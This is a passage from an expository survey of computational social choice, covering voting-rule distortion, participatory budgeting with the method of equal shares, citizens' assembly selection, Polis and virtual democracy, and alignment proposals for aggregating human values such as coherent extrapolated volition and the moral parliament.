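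The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the highest total utility of any alternative and the total utility of the winner. The worst case is over all profiles and all utilities consistent with them. A rule with a distortion of 1 would always pick an alternative with the highest total utility.

Suppose 100 voters choose between a and b, and each voter's utilities for the two add up to 1. Fifty-one voters value the two almost equally but slightly prefer a. The other 49 care only about b. Majority rule elects a, which has a total utility of about 25.5, although b has about 74.5, or 2.9 times as much. No rule that uses only rankings can avoid the risk of such a loss. The ballots would look the same if the 51 cared only about a and the 49 were almost indifferent, and then electing b would be slightly worse.

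Giving each voter one unit is a strong assumption. Without it, the 51 voters might get a millionth of a unit from a and nothing from b, and the ratio could grow without limit. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) observes that if utilities can take any values, no rule, even one that uses a lottery, has a much better worst case than ignoring the ballots and drawing an alternative at random. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, defends the standard assumption, arguing that it gives every voter equal weight. But this means a voter whose livelihood depends on the result counts no more than one who hardly cares.

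Even with this assumption, the guarantees are poor. With m alternatives and n voters, at least n/m voters rank the plurality winner first. Each of those voters gives their favourite at least 1/m of a unit, so the winner's total is at least n/m². No alternative's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 with ten alternatives. The distortion of every other rule that doesn't use a lottery also grows at least in proportion to m².

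The Borda count can do arbitrarily badly on this measure. If one voter ranks four candidates a, b, c, d and another ranks them d, b, c, a, then b wins with 4 points, ahead of a and d with 3. If each voter cares only about their first choice, b is worth nothing to either of them. Many people would still call b a sensible compromise, and Lang calls plurality "very poor". A measure that puts plurality among the best rules and Borda among the worst is probably not a good guide to choosing between them.

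Choosing by lottery reduces distortion a great deal. Craig Boutilier and colleagues proposed a rule that starts with a coin toss. On heads, it draws an alternative with equal probability, and on tails, it draws one with probability proportional to its score, where each voter gives 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third and so on. The distortion of this rule grows only slightly faster than the square root of m, and no lottery can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor.

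Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, drew every voter's value for every alternative independently from the same distribution and found that all voting rules have high distortion on average, not only in the worst case. If each value is either 0 or 1, however, asking each voter a single question about their utilities brings the average distortion close to the best possible. The high distortion arises mostly because rankings leave out information about utilities that no method of counting them can recover.

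### Distances instead of utilities

Much better guarantees are possible if voters and alternatives are points in some space and voters prefer whatever is closer, as when choosing where to build a library. Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl introduced this version, metric distortion, in 2015. The goal is to keep the average distance between the voters and the winner small, using only the voters' rankings and not their locations.

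A Condorcet winner's average distance from the voters is at most three times that of the best alternative. Call the Condorcet winner a, the best alternative b and the distance between them D. At least half the voters are no further from a than from b, so each of them is at least D/2 from b, and the average distance to b across all voters is at least D/4. Each of the other voters is at most D further from a than from b. Because they make up at most half of all voters, the average distance to a exceeds the average distance to b by at most D/2, which is at most twice the average distance to b.

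No rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 without a lottery. Suppose a and b are a kilometre apart and the voters split evenly between them. If the rule picks a, a's supporters may all live at the midpoint while b's supporters live at b. The average distance is then 750 metres, compared with 250 if the rule had picked b. The same can happen in reverse if the rule picks b. A coin toss gives an expected average of 500 metres, a ratio of 2.

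In 2020, researchers found the first rule that guarantees a distortion of at most 3 even when there is no Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule guarantees only 5. Plurality Veto, which Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe published in 2022, is a simpler rule that also guarantees 3. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points, until only the winner has any left.

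In the eleven-voter election, Peter starts with 4 points, Paul with 5 and James with 2. If the groups take their turns in the order of the table, Paul wins. If the two voters who rank Paul, Peter, James go first, they eliminate James, and Peter wins. Both results satisfy the guarantee, but few electorates would accept that the order of turns can decide an election. Kizilkaya and Kempe later published a version in which all voters remove points simultaneously.

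Lotteries beat 3, and the best ones known use or generalise maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery is a random choice over alternatives that no other random choice beats on average in majority comparisons. In the thirteen-voter cycle it elects Peter with probability 5/9, James with 3/9 and Paul with 1/9. In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues mixed maximal lotteries with another rule and reached 2.753. In 2026 the record fell to 2.5, then to Shah's 2.1441, and then to 2.1248, which Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. Shah obtained his proofs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the main ideas in the analysis by Cai and colleagues came from that model and GPT-6 Astra. These are the best guarantees now known:

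| | Without a lottery | With a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities, one unit per voter | grows in proportion to m² | grows in proportion to √m |
| Distances | 3 | 2.1248 (no rule can go below 2.1126) |

A lottery over many candidates is hard to explain and audit, and it may elect someone most voters find unacceptable. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proved that a lottery over just two candidates can always achieve a metric distortion below 3, though in general only slightly below.

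Few people believe political opinions really are points in a space. Cai and colleagues answer that the guarantee holds for every arrangement of points that fits the ballots, so they can fairly treat low distortion as a sign that a rule does not behave unreasonably.

### Votes as evidence

Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century philosopher, thought that nuns who voted for an abbess were discovering which candidate was truly the best. If there is a right answer, each vote is evidence about it and a voting rule is a way of estimating it. The Marquis de Condorcet developed this view in 1785, Peyton Young made it precise in 1988, and computer scientists took it up in 2005.

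Assume there is a correct ranking and that each voter puts each pair of candidates in the right order with the same probability p, which is above one half. The voter judges each pair independently and starts again if the answers form a cycle. The likelihood of a ranking is the probability that the voters would have cast these ballots if it were the correct one. Each agreement between a ballot and the ranking contributes a factor of p to the likelihood, and each disagreement a factor of 1 − p. The maximum likelihood ranking is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements, which is the one Kemeny's rule selects.

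In the thirteen-voter profile, the ranking Peter > Paul > James has 16 disagreements with the ballots, and the next-best ranking, Paul > James > Peter, has 18. If p is 0.6, the first ranking is (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as likely as the second to have produced the ballots. Other assumptions about how voters make mistakes lead to other rules, so the strength of this argument for Kemeny's rule depends on how accurate its model of error is.

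If the ballots express tastes, a voter in the minority has not made a mistake, and the rule has to find a compromise. Whether ballots express tastes or beliefs about a fact also affects how much each one should count. Lang gives the example of seven people who try to identify the district of Paris in a photograph and may tick several answers. Three districts tie with four ticks each. But someone who ticks one district probably knows the place better than someone who ticks nine, and giving more weight to shorter answers singles out the correct district. In an election, the same weighting would give voters more influence just because they like fewer candidates.

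### Short ballots and long lists

Classical theory usually assumes that every voter ranks every candidate, which few people would do with dozens of candidates. Sometimes partial rankings are enough to determine the winner. In another of Lang's examples, four voters are using the Borda count to choose between five candidates and have named only their top two, in order: a and c, a and c, b and c, c and e. Candidate c already has 13 points. Even with the best possible places on the rest of the ballots, a can reach only 12, b 10, e 9 and d 8. So c is a necessary winner, and the voters can stop without ranking the remaining candidates.

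In the worst case, voters still have to give their full rankings, which takes about 525 bits per voter with 100 candidates. Under Plurality Veto, each voter names only two candidates, a favourite and later a least favourite among those remaining, which takes about 13 bits. A group that accepts the factor of 3 can therefore collect about a fortieth as much information.

The number of alternatives also grows exponentially with the number of parts in a decision. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers. Voting on each question separately spares voters from ranking these combinations, but it can produce the outcome they all consider worst. Suppose three partners each want to start a different pair of three projects, and all agree that the worst outcome would be to start all three, which would bankrupt them. Each project wins by two votes to one, so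 they start all three. Computer scientists have adapted languages from AI that let voters state compactly that one preference depends on another, but ballots that allow more of these dependencies take voters more work to fill in.

### Whether the field revived social choice theory

Brandt and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the arrival of computer science had arguably contributed to "a revival of social choice theory as a whole". Aziz and colleagues more cautiously report that people have claimed this, and Lang writes that AI researchers helped to revitalise the field. This praise all comes from members of the computational social choice community.

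In their survey, Haris Aziz and colleagues give the example of envy-free cake cutting. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share. Two people can achieve this if one cuts and the other chooses, but the problem is much harder for larger groups. Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found the first procedure that works for any number of people with a fixed limit on the number of cuts, which experts had believed was impossible. For n people, the limit is n to the power n to the power n and so on, with six n's in all, so the procedure is impractical.

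This result settled an old open problem that economists had largely neglected. In his foreword to the handbook, the economist Hervé Moulin writes that research on cake division had no noticeable influence on the growth of mechanism design, partly because mathematicians did most of it. He expected computational social choice to make this research better known. The result is therefore good evidence that computer scientists could solve hard problems in social choice, but weaker evidence that they changed what economists work on.

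Work on dividing indivisible goods is a more typical contribution. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol must share five items, and both Ann and Carol value the first item more than the other four together. At least one of those two will envy whoever gets it. Computer scientists therefore studied weaker standards that some division always meets. One allows Ann to envy Bob only if removing a single item from his share would end her envy. Lang counts more than 200 papers on fair division of this kind between 2016 and 2022.

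Economists joined in. Moulin describes an "intense dialogue" between the two disciplines, and the economist William Thomson wrote the introduction to fair allocation in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*. Maurice Salles (2017), a social choice theorist who reviewed the handbook, found no defects in it and recommended it to all social scientists interested in voting. He remarked, however, that computational hardness has not been much of an obstacle to voters who try to manipulate elections.

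Salles also compared the book with the standard handbook of social choice and welfare, which Arrow and Sen edited with Kotaro Suzumura. He found almost no overlap on rights, justice, poverty, freedom or responsibility. This did not surprise him, since much of that theory needs no computation. But it does limit the claim of a revival "as a whole", because computer scientists revived the study of voting and fair division and mostly did not take up questions about what people owe each other.

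## Collective-decision platforms built by computer scientists

Computer scientists who wanted their rules to be used have rarely started with national elections. Procaccia complained that political voting rules are "not good, but they are difficult to change" (Spice, 2016, *RoboVote Helps Groups Make Decisions Using AI-Driven Methods*). Brandt and colleagues point out that designers can switch freely between rules when little is at stake, which makes smaller decisions easier to experiment with.

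### Polls, rents and inheritances

Andrew Myers of Cornell University built the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), which had reached version 2.9 by January 2008. Anyone can set up a poll. Voters rank the choices, and CIVS elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there is a cycle, CIVS offers several ways to resolve it, including minimax, added in 2017, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the narrowest. In the thirteen-voter cycle, minimax elects Peter, who loses to James by one vote, while Paul loses to Peter by three and James loses to Paul by five.

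In December 2024 CIVS released anonymised ballots from 22,477 polls. The service was still running in February 2026, when Choi (2026) announced that OpenStack, an open-source software project, would use it for an election. OpenStack's problems with CIVS were mostly practical. CIVS sends ballots only to people who have agreed to receive its e-mails, and OpenStack gives this as one reason why far fewer than its roughly 650 active contributors voted.

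Procaccia and Jonathan Goldman, then a student at Carnegie Mellon University, launched Spliddit in November 2014 to give people free access to methods of fair division. *Making the World Fairer* (Shah, 2017) describes its five tools, which divide rent, goods, chores, taxi fares and credit for joint work. The rent tool guarantees that nobody would prefer another person's room at its price.

Suppose Ann and Bob rent a flat for $2,000 a month. Ann thinks the large room is worth $1,300 and the small one $700, while Bob thinks they are worth $1,100 and $900. If Ann takes the large room and pays between $1,100 and $1,300, the division is envy-free, meaning neither wants to swap. But at $1,100, Ann pays $200 less than her room is worth to her, while Bob pays exactly what his is worth to him. When Procaccia and colleagues asked Spliddit users about their own flats, the users thought it significantly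 fairer to make the smallest gain as large as possible than to pick an arbitrary envy-free division. Here that means Ann pays $1,200, which leaves each of them $100 better off. Spliddit has divided rent this way since April 2015. In this example, the change also answers a complaint in *Robust Rental Harmony* that Spliddit tends to choose rents at which the slightest change in a tenant's valuations creates envy, as it would for Bob at $1,100.

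A user's complaint also led the researchers to change the tool for dividing goods. The user was trying it out on an inheritance and found a simple case in which the result looked plainly unfair. In May 2016 the researchers replaced the algorithm with one that maximises the product of the values people receive. If three heirs value five items equally, for example, the new algorithm gives them two, two and one (a product of 4) rather than three, one and one (a product of 3). It also ensures that if one person envies another's share, removing a single item from that share would end the envy.

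Spliddit's users asked for help with cases that the theory had not covered, such as housemates who can only afford a certain rent, couples who need to share a room, and doctors who want some shifts but dislike others. By 2017 the site had more than 100,000 users and had solved over 35,000 problems, most of them about rent. It stopped working in 2022, but Nisarg Shah and Soroush Ebadian later revived it. The Vector Institute now says Spliddit has helped more than 250,000 people.

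Procaccia, Shah and two others launched RoboVote, a voting site, in November 2016. It treats matters of taste, such as where to go for pizza, differently from questions with a right answer, such as which company will earn the most next quarter. For matters of taste, it uses the voters' rankings to look for the option with the highest total utility, which is also the aim of research on distortion.

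For questions of fact, RoboVote treats ballots as evidence about the true ranking. Unlike the argument for Kemeny's rule, it assumes no particular pattern in voters' mistakes. According to Spice, it looks for an answer that is provably as close as possible to the truth. The abstract of a research grant for the project, reproduced on Grantome, describes this as protection against the worst possible errors.

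### Public budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Most cities use what computer scientists call the greedy rule, which funds projects from most votes to fewest until the money runs out. Ashish Goel's group at Stanford University built an open-source platform for these elections. The group also studied knapsack voting, in which each voter chooses a set of projects that fits within the budget.

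The greedy rule allows the largest group of voters to spend everything. Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron devised the method of equal shares to prevent this, and in 2021 they and Grzegorz Pierczyński extended it to projects with different costs. It works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Find the projects whose supporters have enough money left between them to pay the full cost. Fund the one with the most votes, counting supporters who can't pay a full part of the cost as less than one vote each.
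3. Charge the cost to its supporters as equally as possible, and repeat until no group can pay for another project.

Suppose ten residents have €1,000 to spend, so each controls €100:

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Greedy rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | €600 | 6 in the north | Funded | Funded, at €100 each |
| Skate ramp | €400 | 5 of the same 6 | Funded | Supporters have no money left |
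| Bus shelter | €300 | 4 in the south | Not funded | Funded, at €75 each |
| Benches | €100 | The same 4 | Not funded | Funded, at €25 each |

The method usually leaves some money unspent because no remaining group can pay for a whole project. The Polish town of Wieliczka, which in April 2023 became the first to use equal shares, dealt with this by calculating the result as if voters had more money. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* that the program repeated the calculation with 1 złoty more per voter each time and stopped before the winning projects cost more than the real budget.

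Wieliczka had 1 million złoty to spend and 6,586 voters, which came to about 151 złoty each. The repetitions raised this to 313, and 30 of the 64 projects won. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion*, published the results with an explanation of why particular projects had lost. The supporters of one project that cost 50,000 złoty had 49,998 left to spend on it. The researchers also calculated what the greedy rule would have done with the same ballots:

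| | Equal shares | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who got none of the projects they voted for | 18% | 28% |
| Average number of winning projects each voter had voted for | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Greatest distance from a resident to the nearest winning project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

This comparison comes from a team that included the method's inventors. It assumes that people would have proposed the same projects and cast the same votes under the greedy rule. Counting projects also favours a rule that funds many cheap ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) compared the two rules on 35 budgets and found that equal shares did better on every measure of fairness but slightly reduced total voter satisfaction.

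About half of Wieliczka's voters had chosen only one project, so if that project lost, their money could not help fund another. When the Polish town of Świecie adopted the method in September 2023, it therefore required everyone to choose at least three. *Świecie 2023* reports that the town also excluded projects with too little support for their cost. This rule removed a project that would have taken 48% of the budget with votes from 15% of voters.

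The Swiss town of Aarau combined equal shares with a ballot on which voters distributed ten points among at least three projects. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, report that 1,703 people voted on 33 projects in 2023, using an extended version of the Stanford platform. Equal shares funded 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded 7. The third most popular project, "Wild bees' paradise", had the support of a third of the voters but lost because it would have taken 40% of the budget. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) found that equal shares also often rejected one of the four most popular projects in data from earlier elections.

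In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) asked 180 students in Zurich to vote on 24 fictional projects and then judge two outcomes, one from equal shares and one from the greedy rule, labelled only A and B. Of the students, 87% considered the equal-shares outcome fairer. Students tended to rate the greedy outcome as fairer if more of their own choices had won, but the researchers found no significant link of this kind for equal shares.

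They then gave each student one of three explanations: how the two rules work, how satisfied individual voters were, or how the money was spread over districts and types of project. All three raised the fairness rating of equal shares. The explanation of the rules raised it most, from 0.54 to 1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2. Yet only 49% of the students who received that explanation said they understood equal shares well, compared with 87% for the greedy rule. The students had nothing at stake, so residents who have lost a real playground may be harder to persuade.

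Other researchers had designed budget rules to maximise total welfare in the worst case, but Yang and colleagues think these would be difficult to explain and justify to voters. Aarau chose equal shares, a rule it could explain. The city described the rule on its website before the vote and afterwards showed how much each district had received.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly chosen people who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers usually have to choose from volunteers, who are not typical of the population, so they set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. The quotas make the panel resemble the public but can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of selection.

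Suppose a panel of two must have one man and one woman, and one person under 40 and one over 40. The volunteers are ten younger men, ten older women, one older man and one younger woman. The organiser can pair a younger man with an older woman in 100 ways, but can pair the older man with the younger woman in only one. If the organiser draws one of these 101 panels at random, the older man has about a 1% chance of being selected, while each younger man has about a 10% chance.

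Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues published a fairer method in *Nature* in 2021. Their algorithm looks for a lottery over all the panels that meet the quotas that makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. In the example, it picks the rare pair with probability 1/11, which gives all 22 volunteers the same chance. Full equality is usually impossible with real volunteers, but the algorithm gets as close to it as the quotas allow. Organisers had already used it to select more than 40 assemblies when the article appeared, and Procaccia and colleagues offer it free on the website Panelot.

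### Opinion mapping

Polis, which Colin Megill and two colleagues began building in Seattle in 2012, helps large groups find statements they agree on. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which limits quarrels.

The program records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which participants' votes differ most, and places everyone on a map along those directions. People who vote alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm divides the participants into a few groups, using the number of groups that gives the clearest separation.

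Polis then looks for statements that appeal to every group. It scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, after a small correction for statements with few votes. Suppose one group has 90 members and another has 10. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second agree with a statement, 82 people support it, but it scores only 0.09. A statement that 70% of each group supports has only 70 supporters but scores 0.49. Multiplying the shares protects small groups much as multiplication protects heirs on Spliddit.

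The groups on the map depend on who takes part and what they write. If participants submit many versions of one statement, for example, the issue it addresses has more influence on where everyone appears.

The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan, where civic volunteers and the government ran a consultation process called vTaiwan. In 2015 they used Polis to discuss Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents of the company, but nearly everyone agreed that the government should use the occasion to make taxi firms improve their service. The government drew on such points of agreement when it wrote new rules for app-based taxis, though it was not obliged to. A nonprofit organisation now maintains Polis as open-source software, and AI companies have used it to consult the public.

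### Predicted votes

All these systems need people to vote on each decision. With "virtual democracy", a program learns how each person votes on example dilemmas, predicts how they would vote on a new one, and combines the predictions with a voting rule.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a trial system of this kind and presented it at a conference in 2018. They used data from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a driverless car should save when it cannot save everyone. Their system estimates how much weight each visitor gives to features of a dilemma, such as how many people are at risk and how old they are. Simulating a vote among 1.3 million people would take too long for a car that must decide immediately, so the researchers averaged these weights in advance. They proved that, under their assumptions about how people choose, many voting rules,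 including Borda and Copeland, would select the option that scores highest on the averaged weights.

Averaging has a drawback when the same people keep disagreeing. If 60% of voters always want the car to save the passengers and 40% always want it to save the pedestrians, and both groups feel equally strongly, the car will save the passengers every time. Under equal shares, a 40% minority controls 40% of the budget, but this system decides each dilemma separately and gives the minority no such protection.

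Predictions can also be wrong. Kahng, Lee and colleagues proved in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019) that the Borda count usually gives the same result with slightly wrong predictions as with people's true preferences, while a large family of rules that follow majority contests does not. A few wrong predictions can reverse a close contest between two options, but the Borda count adds up many comparisons, so the errors tend to cancel out. This is a practical reason to prefer Borda to the Condorcet rules that CIVS uses, but only when a program has to guess the votes.

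In a 2019 project called WeBuildAI, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried virtual democracy at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that decides which local charity receives each food donation. Staff, donors, volunteers and charities each built models of their own preferences by comparing pairs of possible recipients or by writing a scoring rule, using factors such as distance, poverty and the time since a charity's last donation. The participants also decided how much weight each group should have, and gave the most to the staff.

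For each donation, the models rank the charities and the Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member then sees the leading options, with an explanation, and makes the final choice. When the researchers tried the system on past donations, it distributed them more fairly than the staff had. Participants also learned more about how algorithms work, and building the models revealed inconsistencies in how the organisation had made decisions.

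### Adoption and legitimacy

Few public bodies have adopted these methods. *Election Results*, a list kept by the equal-shares team, includes only three elections, all in 2023, although Pournaras and colleagues also report later votes in Aarau. In June 2025 Warsaw still used the greedy rule for a citywide vote with 61,668 ballots, according to the election database Pabulib. Most fair-division algorithms remain confined to research papers, according to the developers of *Fast & Fair*, a fair-division website presented in 2024.

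Pournaras and colleagues describe a "chicken and egg" problem. Politicians hesitate to try an unfamiliar rule without evidence that it works, but researchers cannot collect that evidence until someone tries the rule. Sites like Spliddit are easier to introduce because a few housemates can agree to use them, but they are hard to keep running because they depend on academics who have other work to do.

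A fair rule also does not give anyone the right to impose its result. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that if citizens' assemblies made binding decisions, everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they had not chosen and could not hold to account. A fairer lottery does not answer this objection, because it improves volunteers' chances of taking part without giving the rest of the public more control.

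The objection is weaker in Aarau, where the city decided to hold the vote and every resident could follow the result. Voters surveyed there considered equal shares more legitimate than the greedy rule. But only about 8% of residents voted, and their opinions are weak evidence of what the others thought. The organiser of a Polis consultation chooses the question and can ignore the answer, so a government could use the map to justify a decision it had already made.

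Virtual democracy has the weakest claim to legitimacy when it relies on data such as the Moral Machine's. Visitors to that website answered hypothetical questions and had not agreed to make rules for real cars. They also cannot correct a model that misrepresents them. The participants in WeBuildAI knew what their models were for and could check them, and a person still made the final decision. But the researchers and the organisation chose who took part, and a model can keep voting after the person it represents has changed their mind.

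## Aggregating human values in alignment writing, 2004 to 2022

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a machine that would predict what people would want if they were wiser, whereas virtual democracy predicts how they would vote as they are now. He had in mind a superintelligence capable of shaping everyone's future, so a bad way of combining people's wishes could do far more damage than it would in dividing a city budget.

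### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humanity is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. A machine would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would develop, and act where the predicted wishes agree.

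The proposal relies on wishes converging, but Yudkowsky did not require unanimity. A shared preference counts for more if people hold it strongly and consistently, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp, Yudkowsky thought this would probably justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with them.

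When people's wishes diverge, the machine should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut down safely. This is close to a rule that ranks one option above another only when nearly everyone does. Such a rule avoids Arrow's theorem by giving many people a veto. Leaving a question open also has consequences, since a practice that half of humanity wants to stop will continue if the other half wants to keep it.

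Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky doubted whether the balance of agreement should be fixed in advance, since a process that had to compromise on everything could hardly get rid of compromise. He recast CEV as a first step that would find out what decision procedure people want and, if necessary, replace itself. He rejected starting with a separate wish for each individual because a collective process could later choose that arrangement, whereas separate individuals could never rewrite the rules between them.

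Yudkowsky worried that the first step could still go badly. Even after extrapolation, 80% of people might be selfish and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to let anyone create and torture artificial people. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the project.

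### The moral parliament

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, developed a different way to handle conflict, meant for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. To protect minorities, Bostrom had the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins.

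Suppose the parliament has 100 delegates and two issues to settle:

| | First theory (60 delegates) | Second theory (40 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning issue 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Value of winning issue 2 | 10 | 1 |

Under ordinary majority voting, the first theory's delegates win both issues and have no reason to bargain. But if they think they have only a 60% chance of winning each issue, they expect a value of 6.6, and the second theory's delegates expect 4.4. Both sides do better if the second theory's delegates get issue 1 and the first's get issue 2, which is worth 10 to each.

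People interested in CEV saw that the same bargaining could let a small group with strong wishes prevail over an indifferent majority. But in 2023 Thomas Cederborg pointed out a danger in bargaining between people who would otherwise face a random draw for control. If 1% of people want to make everyone else suffer, and this would be 100 times as bad for the others as a good future would be good, the others would expect to lose from the draw. Counting a good future as 1, the draw is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them. They would therefore accept a future worth nothing to them to avoid being harmed, and the 1% could demand everything. Drawing a ballot at random is strategy-proof, but Yudkowsky agreed that this danger was reason enough not to start negotiations from a random draw.

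In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed CEV at length and shared the worry that much of humanity might have "base or evil preferences". He considered telling a machine to do whatever is morally right instead, or to follow humanity's CEV but take only morally permissible actions. The second option would protect the 20% if there are moral facts and the machine can discover them.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

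Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, observed in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020, published online in 2017) that CEV is a social choice procedure, although hardly anyone had discussed it as one. His searches found one exception, a brief mention of social choice in Tarleton (2010), a report also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Machines that learn ethics from the people around them have the same structure, and Baum argued that their designers must answer three questions before the learning starts.

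Standing concerns whose views count. If a driverless car learns only from its passengers, it may drive fast and pollute more, because nobody outside the car has a say. Children under 15 made up about a quarter of the world's population when Baum was writing, and future generations could outnumber everyone alive. Animals and AI systems might also deserve standing, but an AI system that can be copied without limit could outvote everyone else.

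Measurement is the problem of finding out what those people value. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity, partly because the researchers measured them differently. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that infers her values from her driving will speed, while one that asks how she thinks she should drive will save energy.

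CEV was meant to resolve such contradictions through reflection, and Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended theories based on ideal preferences for the same reason. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful thought that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. He probably did not start with that view.

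Aggregation is the step that voting theorists study most. Baum gives an example of a Condorcet cycle and notes that weighing preferences by strength could break it. But this requires a common scale for comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. Without a deliberate rule, the people who interact with a system most may have the most influence on it, as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned obscenities from a persistent minority of Twitter users.

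Yudkowsky had suggested starting with the people alive today and letting them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Baum replies to such proposals that the first electorate shapes every later one, just as American women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Designers therefore cannot "let the AI figure it out". Yudkowsky had conceded much of this when he wrote that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision", so the disagreement is about how much it matters. Baum thinks that using social choice only reduces how far designers impose their own views, and that answering his three questions matters more than deciding whether to use social choice. But a reduction may be worth having, since counting every adult equally imposes less than counting only the designers.

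Mahendra Prasad, a political scientist, was more willing to recommend a particular rule. In a 2018 chapter, "Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem", he proposed approval voting, which he interprets as asking what people would consent to. In a talk the following year he described three friends ordering a pizza. Two prefer pepperoni but would accept cheese, and the third accepts only cheese. Cheese therefore has everyone's consent, even though a majority prefers pepperoni. Prasad argues that approval voting avoids Condorcet cycles and satisfies independence. This holds only if voters' approvals stay the same when the options change, but someone who would accept cheese when the alternative is pepperoni might not accept it if mushroom were available.

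Prasad also asked what conditions make a vote worth following. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them simply copy the remaining person, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Prasad's example is a class of three-year-olds who copy a four-year-old bully when deciding whether to cross a road. In that case the teacher should be a dictator until the children learn to judge for themselves.

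Vincent Conitzer, who had studied how hard elections are to manipulate, came to the same problem through machine learning. In 2017 he and several colleagues considered two general ways to build moral AI: extending game theory to represent moral considerations, and training a program on people's judgements of example cases. The second approach does not settle what the program should do when it predicts that people would disagree. Conitzer returned to this question in *Social Choice for Moral AI* (2023).

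### Serving people with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem had suggested resolving conflicts between people's interests by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that if people disagree about the facts, fixed weights no longer suffice to make a policy Pareto-optimal. A policy is Pareto-optimal here if no other policy would give one person more, by that person's own expectations, without giving someone else less.

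Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

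A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. If Alice's share of the total weight is between one third and two thirds, it always splits the cake, and with any other weights at least one of them expects no more than 20. The solution is to multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. These are the weighted totals that the robot compares:

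| | Equal weights | Weights after a red cake |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 3 |

The same calculation applies to every later observation. If a second cake is also red, and Alice and Bob made independent predictions with the same probabilities as before, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. The robot also uses each person's own beliefs, updated on what the robot has seen, to judge how well an action would serve that person.

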